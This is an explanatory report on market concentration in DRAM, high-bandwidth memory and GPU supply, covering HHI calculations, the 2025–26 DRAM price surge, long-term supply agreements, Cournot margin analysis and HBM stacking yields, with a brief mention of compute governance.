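# Market concentration in DRAM and GPU supply, and what it means for AI compute and its governance

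## Memory chips, graphics chips and how market share is measured

AI systems use both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), processors built to do many calculations at once. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, while Nvidia, AMD and Intel design most of the GPUs in PCs and data centres. Economists call such markets concentrated. Market shares matter for the cost of AI computing because buyers have few alternatives when a large supplier raises its prices or runs short. They also matter for policy because a rule placed on a handful of companies can cover most of the output. This is the premise of compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or shape AI development.

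### What the chips do

A processor fetches the data it works on from memory. Some of that data sits on the processor itself in static memory (SRAM), which is extremely fast but stores little for the space it takes up, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. Most of it sits in DRAM, on separate chips. A DRAM cell holds one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and it loses its data when the power goes off. In PCs and servers, DRAM usually comes as DDR5 modules.

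Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and wiring them together vertically, according to TechTarget's *What is high-bandwidth memory (HBM)?* The stack sits right beside the processor and passes data to it much faster than a DDR5 module could. HBM is therefore part of the DRAM market, and the rest of that market, including DDR5, is conventional DRAM.

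A PC's main processor, the CPU, has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions. A GPU has far more cores, tens of thousands according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), but each is simpler. This design suited computer graphics, where the same calculation runs for millions of pixels. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can be split up in the same way. Nvidia dates its first GPU to 1999 and CUDA, the software platform that opened its GPUs to other kinds of computing, to 2006. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image recognition competition.

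An AI chip is any data-centre processor built to train or run AI models. Many are GPUs. Others are custom AI chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which cloud companies design for their own data centres. The term excludes the GPU on a graphics card (the separate board in a gaming PC), although some AI developers use these cards.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast an AI chip can generate text. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes this phase as inherently memory-bound and adds that memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Micron advertises more than 2.8 terabytes a second for each stack of HBM4, its newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, so eight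 stacks around one processor would deliver about 22.4 terabytes a second. If the model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes, reading them once takes 140 ÷ 22,400 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds. A single user would therefore get at most roughly 160 tokens a second, however fast the processor does arithmetic.

Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each pass through the parameters. But the chip must then also store intermediate results for every open conversation, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that these can take up as much memory as the model. According to the same review, fetching data from DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. A shortage of HBM can therefore limit AI computing even when there are enough processors.

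### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, which first shipped in mid-2025, illustrates the route from a chip design to a working data centre. Nvidia designs the processor but has no factory, so it orders the manufacturing from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, two of which go into each B300.

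A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at a globally competitive scale, and *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) says they make it in a handful of facilities in East Asia.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one chip. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections.

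The finished chip goes into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell many of them, and some large cloud companies assemble their own. Most chips of the B300's generation go into racks of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. HSBC analysts have estimated that a B300 rack costs about $3 million. A cloud company or AI developer installs the racks in a data centre and links thousands of them together.

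Custom AI chips have much the same supply chain, with one more company in it. For example, Google sets the architecture of its TPU, and the chip designer Broadcom turns that into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom.

| Company | Headquarters | Main role for AI chips | Runs a foundry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | Makes DRAM, including HBM | Yes |
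| SK hynix | South Korea | Makes DRAM, including HBM | Not for AI processors |
| Micron | United States | Makes DRAM, including HBM | No |
| Nvidia | United States | Designs GPUs | No |
| AMD | United States | Designs GPUs and CPUs | No |
| Intel | United States | Designs CPUs and GPUs | Yes |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Makes processor dies and packages them with HBM | Yes; it sells no chips of its own design |

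Samsung makes memory and also manufactures processors for other companies. Intel makes many of its own processors and offers its factories to outside customers, but it has also had TSMC make some of its graphics chips. Nvidia and AMD, which compete for the same buyers, both depend on TSMC for processor dies and packaging, so they also compete for TSMC's capacity.

Memory and processors are also less separate than they appear in the table. In HBM4, memory makers have begun to adapt the bottom die of the stack to a particular customer's processor, which requires the two companies to work together on the design. In 2026, Nvidia announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK hynix on next-generation memory.

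How an AI chip designer can respond to a shortage depends on what is in short supply. Smartphone and PC makers buy the same advanced processor wafers as AI chip designers, so a designer that needs more wafers can outbid them. Advanced packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so there are few other buyers to outbid, and more supply has to wait for new factory capacity. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the tightest step from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by HBM. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of a leading AI chip.

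### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the three-firm share, which is the combined market share of the three largest suppliers. It doesn't show how that total is split among them. The three-firm share is 90 percent whether the three companies hold 30 percent each or 70, 10 and 10 percent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does take account of it. One squares the percentage share of every supplier and adds the squares:

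HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is their sum, 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The top three companies hold 90 percent of a market split 30, 30, 30 and 10 and of one split 70, 10, 10 and 10, but the first has an HHI of 2,800 and the second 5,200.

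Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is more intuitive. An HHI of 3,000 is equivalent to about 3.3 such companies.

American competition authorities use the index when they review mergers. The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued together, class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to fewer than six companies of equal size. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. After a change of government, the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 merger guidelines* dates his announcement to 18 February 2025. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still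 treats the guidelines as current.

In a market with an HHI above 1,800, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. In the invented market, a merger of the two smallest companies would add 400 points, raising the index from 3,000 to 3,400, because 30² (900) would replace 20² + 10² (500). The presumption applies only to mergers. Selling in a highly concentrated market is not illegal, and a high HHI does not prove that sellers have fixed prices or shut out rivals.

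### Revenue, bits, units and computing capacity

Both measures are calculated from market shares, and analysts of chip markets use four denominators for those shares. Revenue is the money that suppliers take in. Bit shipments are the quantity of memory sold, regardless of price. Units are the number of chips or graphics cards. Computing capacity is the combined computing power of AI chips, often expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in late 2022.

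These can give very different rankings. Here are three invented companies that sell processors:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Price per chip | $2,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of units | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Share of revenue | 18% | 54% | 29% |
| Share of computing capacity | 8% | 42% | 50% |

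Each company leads on one of the three measures. A sells the most chips but comes last in both revenue and capacity, because its chips are small and cheap. B sells the fewest chips and earns the most revenue. C provides half of the computing capacity but earns only a little over a quarter of the revenue. The HHI also varies with the measure, from about 4,690 by units to 4,310 by capacity and 4,010 by revenue.

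Real companies differ in the same ways. Intel has long had the largest share of PC GPUs by unit count, since most of its PC processors have a small GPU built in, but it sells few graphics cards and few AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, estimates that Nvidia's B200, the B300's predecessor, costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Revenue figures include that margin. Company C resembles the maker of a custom AI chip. Revenue figures count Google's TPUs, for example, at the price Google pays Broadcom, with no margin for Google, so a revenue share tends to understate custom chips' share of computing capacity.

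A memory maker's market share usually differs depending on whether it is measured by revenue or by bits. HBM has generally cost more per gigabyte than conventional DRAM, so a maker that specialises in HBM has a larger share of revenue than of bits. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* shows that from 2022 to 2025 the price of a gigabyte of conventional DRAM fell to 0.54 of its earlier level, while the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose. A company could therefore gain revenue share in those years without making more memory. Bits are the better guide to how much memory the world can produce, and revenue is the better guide to who profits.

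How the market is defined matters as much as the choice of denominator. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) ranks Samsung first in DRAM as a whole for the second quarter of 2026 and SK hynix first in HBM.

### Who produces the figures

Most published shares come from a few research firms. TrendForce, in Taiwan, and Counterpoint Research publish quarterly rankings of DRAM makers, and Omdia also covers the memory market. Counterpoint's tracker covers both bits and revenue. Jon Peddie Research counts GPUs and graphics cards. These firms sell their detailed data and publish summaries, usually in whole percentages. The rounding alone makes an HHI calculated from these summaries imprecise. A published share of 40 percent may be anything from 39.5 to 40.5 percent, so its square could be off by about 40 points in either direction.

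Most of the figures are estimates, because companies report revenue by business division and seldom say how many chips of each type they sold. Epoch AI explains its method openly, so readers can see how large the error might be. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's reported revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers said about sales, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number sold. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, it assumed a price of between $25,000 and $32,000 a chip in 2024. Epoch AI also has to spread the results across calendar quarters, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match them.

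Huang later said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) up to October 2025, outside China, and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell. His Blackwell figure counted dies, and each chip contains two, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Estimates this close can distinguish a dominant supplier from a small one, but cannot reliably rank two companies whose market shares differ by a few percentage points.

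Less evidence is available for other designers. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue statements, a model of production costs and an estimate of Broadcom's margin. Amazon has disclosed a volume for one generation of Trainium. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates.

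## The DRAM price rise of 2025 and 2026

DRAM industry revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 4.7 times as much. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Prices rose while the three largest makers were losing market share to smaller ones.

Both totals come from TrendForce, the first from its *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and the second through a trade news report, Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The shares below are shares of revenue, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

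| Quarter | Industry revenue | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron | Three-firm share | The three companies' part of the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | $41.4 billion | 32.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 91.5% | 2,825 |
| 4Q25 | $53.6 billion | 36.0% | 32.1% | 22.4% | 90.5% | 2,828 |
| 1Q26 | $97.0 billion | 38.5% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 89.7% | 2,813 |
| 2Q26 | $154.7 billion | 39.4% | 24.9% | 23.3% | 87.6% | 2,715 |
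| 3Q26 | $192.6 billion | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 87.1% | 2,677 |

The three companies' contribution to the HHI fell by about 150 points over the year. With estimates for the smaller makers added, the whole index fell from roughly 2,850 to 2,760. Both values are far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and both correspond to about three and a half companies of equal size. Since the market did not become more concentrated as prices rose, growing concentration cannot be the reason for the increase.

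The ranking of the three largest DRAM suppliers changed more than their combined market share. Samsung regained first place in the fourth quarter of 2025, when its average price rose by about 40 percent, the largest increase of the three according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). SK hynix's share fell to a quarter of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and recovered most of the loss three months later.

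### Why the trackers disagree

The research firms agree on the size of the market but differ on some companies' shares. They differ most on CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), the largest Chinese DRAM maker. Counterpoint Research first put CXMT's share for the second quarter of 2026 at 7 percent, in figures from 4 August (Herald Business, 2026), then raised it to 10 percent in its September edition. TrendForce estimated 9.5 percent for the same quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

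Three percentage points of that quarter's market are worth about $4.6 billion. The revision also lowered the shares of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron by one point each. The August figures came out five weeks after the quarter ended, so they probably included an early estimate of CXMT's sales that was later replaced with better data. TrendForce's estimate supports the higher figure for CXMT's share.

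The revision has made news reports hard to compare. In November, Counterpoint put CXMT at 9 percent for the third quarter. *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes this as a fall from 10 percent, but it is a rise from the August estimate of 7 percent. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* covers the same release but reports that SK hynix gained three points to reach 29 percent, which is correct only against the August figure of 26 percent.

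Trackers also differ in which makers they list. TrendForce's ranking for the third quarter of 2025, reproduced in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), puts the Taiwanese company Nanya fourth with 1.5 percent and omits CXMT. Counterpoint gave CXMT 5 percent in that quarter. A reader who compared TrendForce's rankings a year apart might conclude that CXMT had only just entered the market.

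A third tracker, China Flash Market, had Samsung ahead of SK hynix in the third quarter of 2025, by 34.8 to 34.4 percent, where TrendForce had SK hynix ahead. The difference was bigger for Micron's revenue. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market* gives $8.98 billion, while TrendForce gives $10.65 billion. This is probably because the companies' financial quarters differ. Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno* (2026), an article on flash memory, notes that one of Micron's quarters runs from June to August, while the Korean companies report for July to September. When prices rise every month, a quarter that ends a month earlier brings in noticeably less revenue.

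Market trackers agree much more closely on the three firms' combined share than on their ranking. China Flash Market puts the share at 91.6 percent and TrendForce at 91.5, although they rank different companies first. For the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint's rounded shares add up to 88 percent, close to TrendForce's 87.1. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, still gives 95 percent, which was about right in 2023 but is too high for 2026.

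### How much came from price

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue grew by 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which agrees with TrendForce's 4.7-fold increase. Counterpoint also reported that bit shipments grew by only about 4 percent. The Italian site TecnoAndroid (2026) presents the shipment figure as growth over the year, while IT之家 and TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369%* (2026) present it as growth over the quarter.

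The quarterly reading is almost certainly correct. TecnoAndroid also reports that Samsung gained five points of market share since the previous quarter and SK hynix lost four, but those are the changes since a year earlier, so the article seems to have confused the two comparisons. The quarterly reading also fits TrendForce's figures. TrendForce reports that revenue rose by 24.5 percent in the quarter, and dividing 1.245 by 1.04 gives 1.197, a price increase of about 20 percent. This is near the 13 to 18 percent that TrendForce had forecast for conventional DRAM contracts.

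Growth over the whole year was probably somewhat higher than 4 percent, though not by much. In the last quarter of 2025, shipments from Samsung and SK hynix grew by a few percent and Micron's fell by about 4 percent, as I-Connect007 and Evertiq (2026) reported. In the second quarter of 2026 the industry's shipments again grew only modestly. The change in price per bit is the change in revenue divided by the change in bits:

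- if bits grew by 4 percent, 4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5
- if bits grew by 10 percent, 4.69 ÷ 1.10 = 4.3
- if bits grew by 20 percent, 4.69 ÷ 1.20 = 3.9

The average price of a bit therefore rose about fourfold or a little more, whichever growth rate is correct. Counterpoint puts the average at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, which implies a price of 42 to 49 cents a year earlier. Server memory cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the previous boom, in 2018.

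The prices of some products rose faster than the average. TechRadar cites contract prices for a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip of $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, a 5.5-fold increase. The price of HBM fell in the year to mid-2026, which lowered the average.

### From the 2023 slump to the shortage

The shortage grew out of a glut. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, leaving the memory makers with large unsold stocks, and prices collapsed. Figures in Asia Business Daily's *Q3 DRAM Sales Increase by 18%* imply industry revenue of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2023, a fourteenth of the figure three years later. SK hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. These losses include flash memory and, in Samsung's case, other chips.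 All three companies cut production and investment.

A memory factory, or fab, takes several years to build, equip and bring up to full output. A company that wanted a new one running in 2026 had to commit the money in about 2023 or 2024, when the outlook gave it little reason to. Revenue had recovered by late 2024, but TrendForce still expected conventional DRAM prices to fall in the fourth quarter (I-Connect007, 2024). Chinese makers were adding capacity, and TrendForce thought HBM production would reduce the supply of other DRAM less than others had feared.

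DRAM prices began to rise in 2025, starting with older products. Large makers were ending production of DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4, in the first half of the year, and buyers who still needed them ran short. According to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, the increases then spread to all types of conventional DRAM.

By then HBM was using a growing number of wafers. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation then entering production, needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. The industry calls this the trade ratio. An HBM die needs extra area for the vertical connections, and one bad die can spoil a whole stack, so a wafer yields fewer usable bits.

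Suppose a maker has 100 wafers, each of which can yield one unit of conventional DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM. If it moves 20 wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM, its output of conventional DRAM falls from 100 units to 80 and it gains 6.7 units of HBM. Total output falls to 86.7 units, even though every wafer is still in use. Growth in HBM production can therefore cause a shortage of conventional DRAM even if demand for conventional DRAM stays flat.

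Demand for conventional DRAM, which CPUs use, rose because AI agents put more of the load on a server's CPUs as they work through tasks in many steps and call on other software. IT之家 reports that, according to Counterpoint, data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two and are moving towards one. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. At the average price of late 2026, that memory costs about $23,000 per CPU.

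The surge in conventional DRAM prices made HBM less profitable than conventional DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found the two selling at nearly the same price per bit, although HBM costs roughly three times as much to make. At equal prices and a trade ratio of three, a wafer of conventional DRAM brings in three times the revenue of a wafer of HBM. HBM prices would have to rise a long way to give makers the same incentive to produce it. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that Counterpoint forecast a sharp rise for 2027, and Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit. Even at $4, HBM4 would earn less per wafer than conventional DRAM at $1.90.

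Cloud companies get priority for the limited output because they pay more and order more. TrendForce reported in early 2026 that cloud companies had accepted higher prices to secure supply, and that every other group of buyers had to match them or lose its allocation. Memory makers then directed most of their additional capacity to servers. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips produced in 2026.

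Phone and PC makers compete for most of what is left. Carmakers are in a particularly weak position because they take a long time to approve new components and cannot easily switch suppliers. Some buyers have turned to the smaller Taiwanese makers, which still produce older types of DRAM. Nanya's quarterly revenue rose from $627 million to almost $4.2 billion in a year, a faster rise than at any of the three large companies.

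### Long-term agreements

Large buyers have responded by signing long-term agreements, which are supply contracts that run for several quarters or years. These often set a price ceiling, which protects the buyer if the market price keeps rising, and a floor, which protects the maker if the price collapses.

Suppose a cloud company agrees to pay the market price, but never more than $1.30 or less than $0.80 per gigabit. It would pay $1.30 if the market price reached $2.00, and $0.80 if the price dropped to $0.50. A DRAM maker that sold half of its output under this agreement and half on the open market would average $1.65 per gigabit in the boom and $0.65 in the slump. The maker gives up some profit in exchange for a smaller loss later and demand it can count on when it decides whether to build a fab.

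The timing of a long-term contract matters a great deal because the two sides set the floor and ceiling around the price at signing. SK hynix signed earlier than its rivals and, as Hwang told Herald Business, agreements from early in an upturn end up below the current market price. SK hynix's revenue grew by 38 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's grew by 63 percent and Micron's by 66 percent. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) also links SK hynix's slower price growth to its long-term contracts.

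Hwang's second reason was that SK hynix depends on HBM more than the others do, and HBM prices had fallen over the year while conventional DRAM prices soared. The published revenue figures don't show how much each effect contributed, but Micron's experience in late 2025 makes the timing explanation plausible. Micron had settled its contract prices before its Korean rivals did, and its average price rose about 17 percent in a quarter when Samsung's rose 40 percent.

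SK hynix recovered in the third quarter, when it sharply raised its prices to cloud companies and its revenue grew by 43 percent, more than twice as fast as Samsung's. Over the two quarters together, revenue rose by 98 percent at SK hynix, 95 percent at Samsung and 83 percent at Micron, so the early agreements seem mostly to have delayed the increase for SK hynix.

By the end of 2026, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the volume purchased, according to TrendForce. The ceilings slow the average increase but shift more of it onto buyers without them. If half of the volume were already at its ceiling, the price of the other half would have to rise by 24 percent to produce an average increase of 12 percent. TechInsights notes that large buyers are the ones with agreements, so smaller buyers bear more of the rise. North American cloud companies ordered more server memory modules even after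 concluding multi-year deals, and TrendForce considers these extra orders the main reason for the third quarter's higher contract prices.

Memory makers are increasingly committing production capacity to large customers in advance. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large customers that cover at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on flash memory.

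### Does concentration explain the price?

Economists' standard formula linking concentration to profit margins comes from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, a few companies sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. A company that makes one more unit gains a sale but slightly lowers the price of everything it already sells. The lower price hurts large companies more, so they limit their output more.

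Let P be the price, c the cost of making one more unit, q the company's output and Q the industry's. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. One more unit lowers the price by P/(εQ), and the company loses that amount on each of its q units. It stops expanding when the gain from the extra unit, P − c, equals the loss, P × q/(εQ). Dividing both sides by P, and writing s for the company's market share q/Q, gives its margin:

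(P − c) / P = s / ε

To get the industry's average margin, one multiplies each company's margin by its market share and adds up the results. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the squared shares divided by the elasticity:

average margin = H / ε

Here H is the HHI as a fraction, so an index of 2,760 becomes 0.276. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 percent, and the formula gives an average margin of 0.276 ÷ 0.5, or 55 percent. This means 55 cents of every dollar of revenue would be left after covering the cost of making the chips.

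Actual margins look higher. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) forecast in April 2026 that the DRAM business would earn $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, a margin of 80 percent. The formula gives that margin if the elasticity is 0.35, but an elasticity chosen to fit the margin doesn't explain it. The formula also gets the direction of change wrong, because the HHI fell slightly over the year and, with a constant elasticity, margins should have fallen slightly too.

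The formula fails here because it assumes that every company could make more and has chosen not to. When a company's fabs are full, it can't make more, so the price rises until demand falls to match supply. Suppose the industry can make 100 units, and AI raises demand at the old price from 100 to 200. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to rise fourfold before buyers cut their orders back to 100. That holds whether three companies own the fabs or thirty do, as long as all of them run at full capacity. The evidence for 2026 fits this account reasonably well. TrendForce reported in the second quarter that suppliers' inventories were at historic lows, which is hard to reconcile with makers keeping finished chips off the market.

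Data from 2023 test the formula in the opposite situation. In the third quarter, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron held about 39, 34 and 23 percent of the market, for a combined share of 96 percent and an HHI of about 3,210, so the market was more concentrated than in 2026. With the same elasticity of 0.5, the formula predicts an average margin of 64 percent, but all three companies reported heavy losses for the year.

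The test is imperfect because the Cournot margin includes only the cost of one more unit. Reported losses also include the cost of fabs already built, which is a large part of the cost of memory, so a company can report a loss while its price is above c. But a margin of 64 percent would normally have covered a good part of those fixed costs. Prices in 2023, as in 2026, depended mainly on the industry's capacity and stock relative to demand.

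Concentration may still matter over a longer period, through its effect on investment. A new fab lowers the price of its owner's existing output, which hurts each of the three large producers much more than it would hurt a small newcomer. By Cournot's reasoning, each of the three therefore has an incentive to build less capacity than it would in a less concentrated market. The revenue figures are not enough to determine whether any restraint came from this incentive, from ordinary caution after the large losses of 2023, or from the collusion that buyers have alleged in price-fixing lawsuits.

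### The effect on buyers

Memory has become one of the largest costs of a data centre. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would take up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecast that total capital spending would rise by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027.

Together, these forecasts imply that for every $100 the cloud companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 of the 2026 sum and $202 of the 2027 sum. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027. Memory spending would therefore rise by $109 in 2027, more than the $99 rise in total spending, and much of that increase would pay for higher prices instead of more computers.

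The 2027 figure depends on prices that may not last, and cloud companies could cut their orders before memory took two-thirds of their budgets. The 2026 estimate is less speculative and already implies that capital spending is growing faster than AI computing capacity.

At contract prices, the eight 16-gigabit DDR5 chips needed for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. Dell expected to raise its PC prices by 15 to 20 percent going into 2026, CSIS reports, and Lenovo and Apple also tied price increases to memory. TrendForce has seen buyers choose modules with less memory to stay within their budgets. According to TechRadar, shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent.

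The shortage favours the largest AI operators. CSIS argues that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft can afford the higher prices and have multi-year contracts that secure their supply. Smaller companies, universities and governments have neither advantage, so they pay more and get less computing capacity. CSIS does not quantify the gap, but the way makers allocate memory also suggests that the largest buyers have an advantage. High prices may also slow the adoption of PCs that run AI models locally, which would leave more people dependent on large companies' data centres.

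### When the shortage might end

Price increases had slowed by late 2026. TrendForce had expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter. For the fourth quarter it expects a rise of 10 to 15 percent, or 15 to 20 percent with HBM included, which implies that it expects HBM prices to rise faster than the rest. It attributes the slowdown to price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers nearing the most they can pay.

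Prices are still rising, but more slowly. In a report of 6 November, TrendForce expected the rise to speed up again in the first quarter of 2027. Peter Shu, the chairman of the memory module company Transcend, expects prices to level off and sees little chance of a decline. Hwang said in November that prices would stay strong through 2027 and that supply would remain tight because the main new fabs will not start production until 2028.

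Company executives have given similar or later dates. Intel's chief executive said in 2026 that he expected no relief before 2028. The chief executive of SK hynix warned of the worst shortage in the industry's history and expected demand still to exceed supply in 2030, even with new fabs. SK hynix benefits if customers believe this, since those who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long agreements at high prices. Micron's two new fabs in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, according to CSIS.

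Forecasts have been unreliable in this cycle. In late 2025, Counterpoint expected the whole memory market, including flash, to bring in a little over $400 billion in 2026. DRAM alone brought in $444 billion in the first nine months. The dates for new fabs are more certain than any price forecast, because a fab that is not yet under construction is unlikely to produce much before 2028. Demand could change faster than supply. If cloud companies cut their AI spending before the new fabs open, the shortage would end sooner than the executives expect, while the makers would still have a great deal of new capacity on the way. Only the price floors in their long-term agreements would then protect them from a slump like the one in 2023.

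## The supply of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips

AI chip designers depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most concentrated part of the DRAM market. They can use a supplier's HBM only after months of testing. HBM became the main limit on AI chip production in 2025, and since then the suppliers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron have gained bargaining power over Nvidia, their largest customer.

### How makers build a stack

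High-bandwidth memory starts like any other DRAM, with memory circuits on a silicon wafer. The maker then etches tiny vertical holes into the wafer and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and data between layers of the stack. The maker attaches the wafer to a carrier and grinds it thin to expose the ends of the vias, then adds small metal bumps on both sides to join each die to its neighbours.

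The vias take up space, so an SK hynix DDR4 die stores 85 percent more bits per square millimetre than one of the company's HBM3 dies, according to SemiAnalysis. The machines that make vias are also the main bottleneck when a company converts a conventional DRAM line to HBM.

The bottom layer of the stack is a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory layers and the processor, so a stack with 12 layers of DRAM has 13 dies. More than a thousand wires connect an HBM3E stack to the processor, so the two have to sit side by side. Stacks fit along only two of the processor's four edges because the other two carry its other connections. Since there is little room for more stacks, makers have added memory by making the stacks taller.

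Higher stacks are harder to make. If each bond between two dies succeeds with probability y, and a stack needs n bonds, the share of good stacks is:

stack yield = yⁿ

If 99 percent of bonds succeed, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would work. At 97 percent, the figures would be 78 and 69 percent. A bad bond near the top wastes the good dies below it. The formula overestimates the yield of tall stacks, because small misalignments that are harmless on their own can add up over many layers. Dies in tall stacks also have to be thinner to fit within the standard height, which makes them more likely to warp or break.

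SemiAnalysis considers the DRAM dies an even bigger problem than the bonding. Power for the upper layers has to pass through all the layers below, and refreshing the memory uses a lot of it. In HBM3E, SK hynix increased the number of power vias almost sixfold and cut the voltage loss by up to 75 percent. Heat is also a problem, because DRAM works poorly when hot and sits next to a very hot processor. Samsung's yield for HBM4 with its newest DRAM was still only about 50 percent in November 2025, according to 陳 (2025), *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士*.

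The supply of bonding machines is concentrated too. The Korean toolmaker Hanmi supplied all of SK hynix's bonders for HBM until SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor, Hanwha. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's fabs. SemiAnalysis estimated that without them, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping its most important products within months, if not weeks. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

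### Why designers test each supplier's memory

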